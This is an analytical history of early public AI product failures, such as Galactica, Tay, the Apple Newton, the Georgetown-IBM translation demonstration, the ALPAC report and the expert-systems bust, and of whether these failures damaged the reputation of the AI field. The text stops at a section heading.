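# Early failures of AI in public products and their effect on the reputation of the field

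## What counts as a failed public deployment of AI

In November 2022 Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text). Meta offered it to scientists as a tool to summarize research, solve mathematics problems and write encyclopedia articles. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), the company took the demo down three days later after an outcry over scientific prose that sounded right but was false, and in some cases offensive.

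Other artificial intelligence (AI) products failed publicly before Galactica. Apple's Newton, a handheld computer released in 1993, misread its owners' handwriting. Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paperclip known as Clippy, shipped with Office 97 and offered users help they had not asked for. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages on Twitter within a day of its launch. Commentators often blame failures like these for lasting harm to the reputation of AI as a field. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as a failure and whose reputation they mean.

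### Products, demonstrations and premature releases

A public-facing product is a system that ordinary people use directly, with their own handwriting, questions or documents, whereas the makers of a demonstration control the input. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes how IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating Russian into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, using sentences its makers had picked. In *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, on the front page of the New York Times, Plumb (1954) saw "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store, but his readers could not try the machine on their own sentences.

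Galactica falls between a research project and a product. Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president for AI research, told VentureBeat a year later that it had been "absolutely a research project" and that people had brought "a product expectation" to it. But anyone could use it, so it was public-facing, whatever Meta intended.

A premature deployment is the release of a system whose errors in real use are more frequent or more serious than its publicity led users to expect. A handwriting recognizer that does well on laboratory samples, for example, may do badly on a note someone scribbles on a train. Expectations matter because every AI system makes errors. Two weeks after Meta withdrew Galactica, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up. OpenAI admitted this in its announcement, and within two months ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Pineau held that Galactica had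 made up less than other models did. If she was right, the error rate alone does not explain why ChatGPT succeeded and Galactica failed. The comparison is loose, though, because Meta aimed Galactica at scientists, who check facts as part of their work, while OpenAI aimed ChatGPT at the general public.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found fault with the other obvious definitions of a working product. Fitness for the intended use is not a useful test when the use is impossible, as with software that is supposed to detect criminality in a face. A vendor's own specification may be too weak a standard. "Meeting stakeholder expectations" is so broad that it includes ethical complaints of every sort. A definition based on expected errors still has some of this last problem, since users differ in what they expect, but errors can at least be counted.

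Without such a limit, the category has no clear boundary. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) compiled a timeline of AI failures that starts in 1959 with the General Problem Solver, a program that could not solve real-world problems. The timeline also includes one game lost by a Go program of world-champion strength. They concede that, on the most extreme reading, any software with an "if statement" is AI and every bug in it is an AI failure.

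Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, use stricter terms from safety engineering. An error is a standing condition, such as a word missing from a recognizer's dictionary. A failure is an event in which the system does not perform its expected function under specified conditions, as when the user writes the missing word and a different one appears. By that definition, every product in this history failed thousands of times. A deployment counts as failed only if it has many such events or a few very serious ones, judged against what users had reason to expect.

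### Three kinds of failure

Some systems make too many mistakes. The first Newton often replaced its owner's handwriting with seemingly random words, and the owner could see each mistake on the screen.

Other systems work, but people do not want them. Microsoft Bob (1995) gave Windows an interface drawn as a cartoon house, with a cartoon dog as a guide. Few users liked the house or the dog, and Microsoft discontinued the product early the next year.

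Tay is the standard example of a system that works until hostile users reach it. Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologized for its messages two days after the launch (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" in a statement that TechRadar's *From the AI Pin to Microsoft Tay* quotes at length. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had overlooked this one.

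The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one kind of failure does nothing for another. More accurate software would have helped the Newton but would not have made users like Bob any better. The distinction also affects who takes the blame. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker say that they exclude hacking and other intentional causes from their timeline, yet they list Tay. Raji and colleagues, who sorted 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021, include failure under adversarial attack (input designed to make a system go wrong) among the failures that appear after deployment. Their approach is better for public-facing products because hostile users are part of the conditions of real use, and a company that opens a chatbot to all of Twitter should expect to meet some.

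An assistant that offers help unasked can also fail by acting when nobody needs it to. This is a false alarm, like a smoke alarm going off because of a frying pan. The opposite failure is a missed case, such as a smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire. False alarms are far more familiar to people. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, a National Fire Protection Association report, cites a 2010 poll in which 43 percent of respondents had had an alarm go off. Of that group, 73 percent blamed cooking and none blamed a fire.

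An engineer can reduce a detector's false alarms by making it less sensitive, but it will then miss more cases. It makes sense to accept a great many false alarms from a smoke alarm, since one missed fire may kill a family. But a writer loses very little by missing a tip about formatting a letter, and will try to turn the tips off if they interrupt ten times a day.

The main cases run from 1954 to 2022:

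| Year | System | What it promised | What went wrong | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Georgetown–IBM translator (demonstration) | Working machine translation in perhaps three to five years | The method covered 250 words; the forecast did not come true | Wide press coverage and high expectations, no product |
| 1980s | Expert systems (programs built from specialists' rules) | Expert judgment on demand | Brittle in situations the rules did not foresee | Enthusiasm collapsed late in the decade |
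| 1993 | Apple Newton | Reading its owner's handwriting | Wrong words in place of what the owner wrote | Better recognizer in 1995; Apple ended the line in 1998 |
| 1995 | Microsoft Bob | A friendlier way into Windows | Poor reviews, few takers | Discontinued in early 1996 |
| 1996 | Office Assistant ("Clippy"), in Office 97 | Help from an animated character | Unwanted interruptions | Last included in Office 2003 |
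| 2016 | Microsoft's Tay | Conversation with 18- to 24-year-olds | Users drew racist messages from it | Offline within a day or so |
| 2022 | Meta's Galactica | Help with scientific reading and writing | Plausible falsehoods | Withdrawn after three days |

### Two hard cases

Poor sales alone do not make a deployment premature. If a handheld computer reads handwriting perfectly but sells badly because its battery lasts an hour, its commercial failure is not evidence about whether handwriting recognition was ready.

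In real products, commercial failure is seldom as easy to separate from AI errors. The Humane AI Pin, a wearable device that took voice commands, cost $700 plus $24 a month, or nearly $1,000 in the first year, and its owner still needed a phone. Those drawbacks would have remained even if the Pin had understood every word. But TechRadar describes it as also slow and often wrong about what its owner meant. It meets the definition because of these errors, though nobody can say how many lost sales they explain. The Rabbit R1, a pocket companion device, comes closer to the imaginary case, since TechRadar's main complaint was that a smartphone already did everything the R1 did, and did it better.

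The Newton raises the opposite difficulty because it failed at launch and improved later. In December 1995 Apple shipped a new recognizer for printed handwriting, which some people called the first usable one. Since "premature" describes a release, the improvement does not change the verdict on the 1993 release, and the 1995 machines should be judged separately. The public may not have judged them that way, because a product's reputation changes after an update only if people who have stopped paying attention hear about the improvement and believe it.

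### Whose reputation suffers

The failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay might have made a person think worse of the product, the company, chatbots in general or the whole field of AI. Writers on the subject easily confuse these four effects.

In its annual report of August 2018, which *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reproduces in part, Microsoft warned investors that flawed AI could bring "brand or reputational harm". It also warned that controversial data practices "by Microsoft or others" could impair the acceptance of AI solutions. Microsoft thus listed damage to its own name separately from damage to the market for AI, which a competitor's conduct could also cause. These warnings describe possible harms and are not evidence that any occurred.

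An AI system can damage an organization's credibility in ways that last after the organization switches it off. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, calls this lasting damage "legitimacy debris". His strongest case is the Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag suspect claims for childcare benefit. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The families never operated the software, so it was not a public-facing product. The case supports a claim about institutions, but it doesn't show damage to the reputation of AI.

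The field's reputation can also be poor while its research advances. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recalls being advised to keep the term "artificial intelligence" off her job applications when she received her doctorate in 1990. Machine learning (programs that derive their rules from data) grew quickly over the next two decades. Most people would now count it as AI, but its practitioners were often eager to distinguish it from AI, which then had a bad name.

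### The common claim and its four premises

The claim that early failures hurt AI as a whole is old, and its proponents have often put it as a forecast. Mitchell quotes the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who in 1984 imagined that autonomous vehicles would fail to appear, that start-up companies would go under and that soon "you can't get money for anything connected with AI". About five years later an AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest, did set in. Trent (2026), in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers*, gives a current version: the public treats AI as a single category, so that mistrust of one provider spreads to all of them. Set out as an argument, the claim has four premises:

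1. People saw the product as AI.
2. Its failure became widely known.
3. People generalized from it to other AI systems.
4. The generalization lasted, and it changed funding, use or decisions about release.

The argument depends on all four premises. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Which premise fails also determines how far the damage spreads. If a failure becomes notorious but nobody generalizes from it, it hurts only the product and perhaps its maker. The following sections test the premises against the historical record, experiments and opinion data.

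Buyers may not have thought of the Newton as an AI product. It went on sale during an AI winter, when, as Scott and Yampolskiy note, far fewer vendors describe their products as AI. They also quote John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence": "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more." If McCarthy was right, the field gets little credit for its successes. That doesn't mean it gets blamed for every failure, because a buyer who thinks of the Newton as a bad notepad has learned nothing about AI.

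The fourth premise has a mixed record as a prediction. In *Deep Learning* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus warned that the whole field could face a sharp downturn in popularity and funding if driverless cars disappointed, for instance by missing full autonomy after many promises. The cars did disappoint. Mitchell recounts that several companies had named 2020 as the year they would arrive, and 2020 passed without them. The downturn did not come, and by early 2023 ChatGPT was among the fastest-growing services in history. McDermott's forecast was more accurate, but failed products were only part of the cause of the AI winter of the 1980s. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) summarizes an account by the computer scientist James Hendler, who traced that winter to several conditions at once. One was a cut in American government funding in the 1970s, well before the products of the 1980s could fail.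 Another was that AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which Hendler regarded as an industrial success.

The causes of a decline in trust are no easier to separate today. Pandey (2026), in *AI's four colliding crises*, attributes that autumn's decline to political defeats over data centers, safety scares, falling technology shares and scandals among executives. Only the safety scares concern how AI systems behave, but a poll taken at such a time measures the combined effect of all four.

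## Machine translation, expert systems and promises the systems could not keep

Machine translation, the use of computers to translate between human languages, is the earliest test of the four premises. American government agencies funded research on it for about a decade and then largely stopped. Much of their hope had come from a successful demonstration.

### The demonstration of 7 January 1954

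Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's Institute of Languages and Linguistics, attended a 1952 conference on machine translation as a sceptic and left an enthusiast. He wanted a practical experiment to show that machine translation could work, so he approached an acquaintance, Thomas J. Watson of IBM. According to Hutchins, Dostert's colleague Paul Garvin did the linguistic work and IBM's Peter Sheridan wrote the program. It ran on an IBM 701, when the world had only about 100 general-purpose computers.

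At IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Latin letters, and the machine printed English translations seconds later. Most of the about sixty sentences came from organic chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." The reporters preferred the others, which covered a wider range of subjects and included "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning."

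The 250 dictionary entries were word stems and endings. Each had one or two English equivalents and a set of code numbers that determined which of the six rules the program applied. Five of the rules chose between two English equivalents, changed the order of two neighboring words, or did both. The sixth copied the English word into the translation.

The Russian word *ugla*, "of an angle", shows how this worked. The program split it into the stem *ugl-* and the ending *-a*. The stem had two equivalents, "coal" and "angle", and a code that made the program check the next entry, the one for the ending. That entry contained the number 222, which meant "take the second equivalent", so the program chose "angle". With the ending *-ya* it would have chosen "coal". Another code, in the entry for *-a*, made the program check the stem's entry for the number 23. The number wasn't there, so the program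 chose the word "of" and put it before the noun.

The rules did not distinguish nouns from verbs or one clause from another. Garvin later conceded that the program could look only at adjacent items. Another member of the Georgetown group, Michael Zarechnak, pointed out that the sample had no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. With a larger dictionary, the program could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same patterns, but Garvin had written the dictionary entries and codes for other topics to fit the particular sentences in the sample.

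A demonstration like this can mislead people even if nobody fakes anything. The English was good because the sample was so restricted. When a word has at most two possible translations, and whoever wrote the rules knows every sentence in advance, the program has few chances to choose badly. A larger dictionary gives each word more possible meanings and makes the choices harder, but an observer who sees good English from a small dictionary will naturally suppose that a large one would produce more of it.

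All the reporters mentioned the limits of the small experiment, and many quoted Dostert, who called it "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation" after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. He also said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But the headlines included "Robot brain translates Russian into King's English", and Hutchins shows in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that many of the articles copied IBM's press release word for word. The release contained Dostert's forecast that translation in important fields might be "an accomplished fact" in five years, perhaps three. IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected a special-purpose translating machine in about the same time.

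Dostert also told the journalists that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. He therefore expected the vocabulary to grow eightyfold and the rules only about seventeenfold, a ratio that nothing in the experiment supported.

Some of the coverage was sceptical. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that machines had so far translated only "a few words of artificial baby talk". Other research groups dismissed the New York event, partly because they disliked research being conducted through newspapers.

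### Why more rules did not help

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hired Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in 1951 to survey the prospects of machine translation, and he came to believe that fully automatic translation of high quality was unattainable. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) made the case with one sentence, "The box was in the pen," about a little boy who has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it in his playpen.

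"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and a translator into French has to choose because French uses different words for the two. Any reader of English who is told that a toy box is "in the pen" chooses correctly without noticing, because toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. Neither the dictionary nor the neighboring words contain that information. Bar-Hillel compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". Both sentences consist of the same words, but "pen" means a writing instrument in the first and a playpen in the second, so a rule that picks the writing sense whenever an inkstand is nearby will get the second wrong.

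Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia and a way to draw inferences from it. He was right about the programs of 1960, but he went too far when he ruled out every "imaginable" program, since present-day language models handle his example sentence easily.

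Bar-Hillel also explained why researchers felt closer to success than they were. If most words in a twenty-word Russian sentence have two or more English equivalents, the sentence has tens of thousands of possible renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three candidates each, only 3⁴ = 81 renderings remain, and the work looks almost finished. He called this impression the "80% fallacy" because the last fifth of the job takes many times the effort of the rest.

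### What the ALPAC committee found

Georgetown received no official support until June 1956, when the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) funded a large project through the National Science Foundation. Soviet interest in machine translation seems to have prompted the grant, and Soviet researchers had in turn read about the New York demonstration. Within months the Georgetown group decided not to continue with the 1954 design.

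By 1964 the agencies wanted to know what they were getting. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human help and that there was no immediate prospect of it. Its main comparisons were as follows:

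| | Machine translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility (scale of 1 to 9) | 4.73 to 5.72, unedited | 7.36 to 8.30 |
| Time from receipt of document | 109 days on average at the Air Force's translation center, with human editing | About 75 days from the center's contractors, for a typical 8,000 words |
| Cost per 1,000 Russian words | $36, with human editing | $40 by Air Force staff, $33 by contractors, about $22 from the government's Joint Publications Research Service |

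The intelligibility scores came from an experiment by John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist on the committee. He took three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book and had 18 undergraduates who knew no Russian rate 144 sentences each, without telling them which translations were by machine. The machine translations averaged around 5, the score Carroll had assigned to sentences whose general idea becomes clear "only after considerable study".

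In a separate test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics texts had 29 percent lower comprehension than readers of human translations and read 21 percent more slowly. When an editor corrected the output, the gaps shrank to 13 and 11 percent. But the editing took away most of the savings and, along with production and the queues between steps, caused much of the delay.

The committee also worked out whether unedited output could pay for itself. The saving per 1,000 words is

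S = C<sub>H</sub> − C<sub>M</sub> − W·N·(T<sub>M</sub> − T<sub>H</sub>),

where C<sub>H</sub> and C<sub>M</sub> are the costs of the human and machine translations, W is a reader's hourly pay, N is the number of readers, and T<sub>M</sub> and T<sub>H</sub> are the hours it takes to read each version. The human translation cost $21.60 and the machine's $7.63. ALPAC put a reader's time at $10 an hour and assumed that machine output took twice as long to read, 0.16 hours instead of 0.08. Every reader then wastes 80 cents, and the saving disappears between the 17th and 18th reader. One agency routinely made 175 copies.

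This calculation is weaker than it looks. The doubled reading time came from Carroll's experiment, in which people were also rating each sentence. If readers are only 21 percent slower, as in the physics test, the break-even point moves to between 65 and 85 readers. Many of the 175 copies may also have gone unread. ALPAC offered its cost estimates "with diffidence", and the quality ratings are stronger evidence for its case against machine translation.

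The committee also doubted that anybody needed machine translation, and saw no point in meeting "some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation". About 500 translators were looking for work through the U.S. Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

ALPAC then printed samples from four recent systems, all translating the same Russian article on space biology. One system translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". Another gave several translations of a word and left the reader to choose, as in "conducted on various/different cosmic aircraft". The committee printed eleven sentences from the 1954 demonstration below these samples and remarked that "the earlier samples are more readable than the later ones."

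Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, regards this comparison as a major flaw. The 1954 program could translate only the kind of sentence its makers had prepared, while the later systems worked on unprepared text, and two of the four were still prototypes. He is right that the comparison doesn't measure progress. But the committee knew that the early sentences were "simple or selected", and it called the early results "deceptively encouraging". The comparison does show how a polished demonstration can hurt the honest work that comes after it, since the later systems had a far harder task but looked like a step backward.

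Hutchins also disputes the best-known number in the report, the $20 million that the government supposedly spent on machine translation in ten years. The sum included conferences, the committee's own expenses and probably a good deal of computer equipment. He estimates that American research actually cost $12 million to $13 million, which he still considers a poor investment.

### After the report

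Hutchins writes that ALPAC ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years, and that for a long time an interest in the field was "almost shameful" and best kept quiet. As late as 1984, a conference on computational linguistics (the study of language with computers) held a panel on whether another ALPAC might be coming.

The decline began before the ALPAC report, which is better understood as public confirmation of a judgment that many insiders had already made. Nelson (1967) wrote in Science that the sponsoring agencies had been growing more pessimistic, and reducing their funds, for four or five years. Projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended in 1962, and Georgetown received no funds after 1963. Some researchers had lost confidence too. Bar-Hillel (1962) counted himself in a "small but apparently growing minority" who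 thought fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified people's work. Oettinger (1963), who later sat on the committee, blamed "over-zealous propagandists" and the wishful thinking of potential users. After the report appeared in 1966, the University of Texas kept its project going until 1975.

Ross Macdonald, the head of the Georgetown project, admitted to Nelson that exaggerated claims had soured many people. He then predicted that machine translation would be freely usable within four to five years, much as Dostert had thirteen years earlier.

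Nelson also found some satisfied users. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists had regularly read unedited machine translations over the previous two years. The service cost no less than a human translator but was much quicker, and the scientists accepted the bad grammar in exchange for the speed. Their needs differed from those of an agency that distributed 175 copies of everything.

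The Academy's committee on science policy feared that the ALPAC report, "read in isolation", might end support for computational linguistics as well. This report calls that effect spillover, a loss of confidence that extends from one system to related ones. The committee therefore asked Pierce to state what computational linguistics needed, and he recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year.

### Expert systems

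AI researchers had a misleading demonstration of their own. In 1971 Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, built SHRDLU, a program that answered questions in English about a simulated table covered with toy blocks. A long conversation between Winograd and the program appeared in AI textbooks for decades. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh writes that Winograd later called the conversation carefully scripted and said the program was never robust enough to work reliably, even with blocks.

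Many researchers concluded from the experience of the 1970s that intelligence requires knowledge, and they tried to supply it one specialty at a time. To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor who treated blood infections, and turned the answers into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". A separate program, the inference engine, applied the rules to a new case. When the system reached a wrong conclusion, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and went back to the specialist for a correction. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the method's chief promoter, held that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly capable professional.

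The best advertisement for expert systems was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). XCON, which started with 480 rules, turned customers' computer orders into detailed lists of parts. DEC estimated that XCON and a companion program saved it over $40 million a year.

Startups sold software for building expert systems, consulting services and expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. Xerox, Exxon, Texas Instruments and other large companies set up AI groups. Governments joined in after Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, which Feigenbaum presented to Americans as a major economic threat. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, with a self-driving vehicle as one of its test cases. Software Memories' *AI memories*, the recollections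 of someone who worked with AI vendors at the time, says the business never grew very large but attracted undue attention.

Few of these systems were public-facing products. Their users were employees, and their buyers were companies and government departments.

### What the panelists of 1984 feared

At the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who designed XCON) opened a panel on the danger of high expectations. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed the discussion. In the worst case McDermott described, funding for AI would disappear and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He thought this unlikely but wanted his colleagues to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

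Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at Science, spent several days discussing AI with people from many walks of life. Most of them made essentially no distinction between AI and computers in general. Their hopes were exaggerated, and so were their fears of surveillance and unemployment. He advised researchers to address those fears.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought that the opinion of big business mattered and that the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant". He said companies were filling their AI groups with people who had read one book on AI, and he expected the companies' presidents to complain to officials as senior as the Secretary of Defense when those groups failed to deliver. Schank had already met a real estate developer who believed that expert systems contained everything a human expert knows. The developer insisted that this was what expert systems were, even after Schank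 told him that nobody could build such a system yet.

B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk" instead of a winter. He rejected the comparison with machine translation, which he thought had rested on too few ideas. He preferred a comparison with biotechnology, where companies had survived extravagant claims and gone back to solid research. But he expected AI to take the blame for systems that unskilled people built. Ron Ohlander of DARPA was even calmer, saying that every kind of military computer project had its failures and that the government kept buying because there were also key successes.

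John McDermott questioned the premise of the discussion. He considered four things customers might be wrong about: what the systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how many projects would succeed, and how often a finished system would make mistakes. He could not see why disappointment over any of these would make a customer stop paying for research. He thought customers would become better informed, and in his experience they were more cautious than he was.

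An audience member then asked for examples of successful expert systems other than XCON. McDermott named several but admitted that he did not know how much most of them were used or how much money they saved.

### The collapse

At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up on its autonomous vehicle. Budget cuts and disappointing results both contributed to the retreat from Strategic Computing. The commercial market also collapsed. Haigh attributes this mainly to the cost of upkeep, because companies that had bought software to automate expertise found that they had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical employees looking after its expert systems.

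For DEC this was probably still a bargain. If the company's claim of $40 million a year was accurate, it saved nearly $700,000 for each of those employees. A smaller company with fewer complicated orders could not expect similar savings. The expert systems market therefore failed largely because DEC's success did not transfer to other buyers, and less because the public saw the machines make mistakes. Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which also began as bold ideas and impressive prototypes in research laboratories but became standard equipment in business.

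John McDermott was right that customers would become better informed, but learning about the costs persuaded them to leave. Schank had correctly identified the people whose disappointment would matter, though maintenance costs did more damage than badly trained staff.

Chandrasekaran's term "dusk" describes the universities fairly well. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh finds no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left the field in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and young researchers. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after peaking in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator notes that busts in AI reduce research funding as well as commercial investment.

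### Researchers who avoided the name "AI"

The renaming that Drew McDermott had imagined took place. During the 1980s people used "expert system" for anything that automated a complex process with rules. In the 1990s companies sold the same basic idea as "business logic". Researchers who worked on neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units) described their work as machine learning, deep learning or big data until well into the 2010s. Haigh attributes this partly to the stigma that the winter had left on the term "artificial intelligence". Mitchell was advised in 1990 to leave the term off her job applications, which fits his account.

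Researchers also avoided the AI label for reasons other than stigma. Those who programmed explicit rules and symbols dominated the AI associations and had earlier pushed neural networks out of the textbooks, so neural network specialists felt more comfortable elsewhere. When the main European AI conference invited machine learning researchers onto its program committee in 2011, few were interested. Others had never used the label, such as IBM's speech recognition group, whose systems learned word patterns from huge collections of text. The group did not think of its work as AI even in the 1970s, before the expert systems bust. Counting the projects that dropped the name would therefore overstate the effect of the failures.

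The label "artificial intelligence" has since recovered so completely that it causes the opposite problem. According to a summary of Haigh's final column in *Communications of the ACM*, "Artificial Intelligence Then and Now", applying the label to large language models leads customers to expect abilities the models lack.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Popular histories describe two AI winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another from the late 1980s. They usually blame the first on a 1973 report to Britain's Science Research Council, in which the mathematician James Lighthill criticized attempts to build a general science of machine intelligence. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh denies that the first winter happened.

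His main evidence is the growth of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, from 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The association as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in English-language publications during the supposed winter.

Haigh also doubts that Lighthill's report had such wide effects. The research council had commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, in Edinburgh, and it is unclear how an attack on that laboratory could have caused an international collapse. He suspects that the story survives because a few famous American laboratories that depended heavily on DARPA really did have a bad decade, and people from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

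Membership figures measure interest among computer professionals, not budgets, and a field can attract members while its largest laboratories lose money. Haigh acknowledges that those laboratories may have suffered, but his figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that failures in the 1960s and early 1970s damaged AI's reputation among the people most likely to enter the field.

He has no such doubts about the later winter, which he calls the real one and describes as a two-decade slump. Even during that slump, AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

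### Whose disappointment mattered

Schank told the 1984 panel that it made no difference what the general public read in Time and Newsweek. The record mostly supports him on machine translation and expert systems. Officials at a few agencies stopped paying for machine translation, and corporate managers, investors and DARPA stopped paying for expert systems. Hutchins writes that ALPAC convinced the general public that machine translation had failed, but he cites no survey.

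The four-premise argument works best if "people" means funders and business customers. Buyers of expert systems knew they were buying AI because the vendors told them so. Only a fairly small circle had to learn of the failure, and that circle judged the whole field by it. By the early 1990s, a startup or a young researcher could suffer for being in AI at all, and the effects lasted for years. Machine translation fits the argument less well. Its failure changed funding for a long time, but ALPAC wanted more money for the neighboring field of computational linguistics, and interest in AI grew through the 1970s.

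AI was especially vulnerable because it had so few sponsors. When three agencies pay for most of the work, one committee can confirm a decision that affects nearly everyone in the field. Consumers, by contrast, did not control research budgets, so a complaint from someone who bought a disappointing handheld computer in 1993 could harm the field only if it influenced an investor, an executive or an official.

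Public feeling can also affect research budgets through politics. In the clearest example from this period, Congress barred DARPA in 1973 from funding work without a direct military purpose, which made it harder for AI laboratories to get DARPA money. Congress was reacting to the Vietnam War and to the military's influence over universities, not to failed AI systems.

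## Handwriting recognition on the Apple Newton and mistakes that anyone can see

When Apple's Newton misread a handwritten word such as "lunch", the user knew immediately, whereas a company might need years of maintenance bills to learn that an expert system was a bad investment.

### What Apple promised and what it sold

In January 1992 John Sculley, Apple's chief executive, coined the term "personal digital assistant" for a pocket-sized device that would be easier to use than a PC. In May he took a prototype of the Newton to a trade show in Chicago. Time's *Newton, Reconsidered* (2012) recounts that the first unit on stage had dead batteries, so Steve Capps, one of the Newton's creators, used another to order a pizza by fax. Markoff's *Marketer's Dream, Engineer's Nightmare* reports that Sculley, on his travels that year, promised a computer that would turn handwritten notes into text and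 anticipate its owner's needs like a secretary.

The first model, the MessagePad, went on sale on August 2, 1993, after six years of development that the Computer History Museum says cost around $100 million. In its press release, *First Newton--The MessagePad--Hits The Market* (1993), Apple said that "Newton Intelligence" would learn the owner's habits and that the device could read both printed and cursive handwriting. Apple expected it to sell for between $699 and $949.

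The trade press was cautiously hopeful. Pen-Based Computing's *Apple Delivers the Newton* (1993) reported that Apple had sold 4,000 MessagePads in two days at a trade show in Boston. The journal found the handwriting recognition "surprisingly good" but doubted that even almost perfect accuracy would satisfy a typical user. It called a market researcher's forecast of 60,000 sales by year-end "extremely optimistic".

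Apple nearly reached that number in two months. On September 30 it announced, in *Newton MessagePad Sales Exceed 50,000* (1993), that the MessagePad was among its fastest-selling products, but it did not specify whether it was counting sales to shops or to customers. The total looks poor mainly in comparison with what Apple expected. According to a 1992 press report cited by Time, the company expected to sell a million Newtons in the first year, whereas 50,000 in two months is a rate of 300,000 a year.

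Reviewers disagreed about the handwriting recognition, partly because they were answering different questions. Walt Mossberg of the Wall Street Journal called it by far the best he had seen but probably still too imperfect for most people. *Apple's Newton MessagePad*, in the Los Angeles Times, called the device worth watching but, for most people, not worth buying. In 1993, a recognizer could easily beat all its competitors and still be too unreliable for taking notes.

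### The jokes

In the week of August 23, Garry Trudeau's comic strip *Doonesbury* showed Mike demonstrating a new "digital assistant" to his wife, who pointed out that he was unemployed and had no appointments to put in it. Pen-Based Computing's *Doonesbury Sends a Wake-Up Call* (1993) describes how the battery died and Mike lost the addresses he had entered, and how his notes turned into things like "lunch with Dlop at Burger Kling". In the panel that people remember, he wrote "Catching on?" and the device produced "egg freckles".

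Trudeau later told Apple's team that he had not tried a Newton when he wrote the series. He wanted to make fun of men and their toys, and the Newton's handwriting recognition was already getting bad press. In a November 1994 episode of *The Simpsons*, the school bullies wrote the reminder "Beat up Martin" on a Newton. The Newton converted this to "Eat up Martha", so they threw it at Martin instead.

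The industry lost at least one favorable article because of the strips. An editor at Pen-Based Computing had been discussing a piece on pen computers with a major airline magazine, which lost interest after the series on the grounds that the technology clearly "isn't there yet". The magazine had judged pen computers in general by one product, on the word of a cartoonist who had not used it. Nothing in the account suggests that the magazine thought any worse of AI.

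The journal agreed with the magazine, arguing that handwriting recognition had to work perfectly because consumers would not accept a washing machine that cleaned only 99 percent of their clothes. That standard is too strict, since people put up with their own typing errors. But Newton owners often could not see how an error had happened, as typists usually can.

### How a dictionary produces the wrong word

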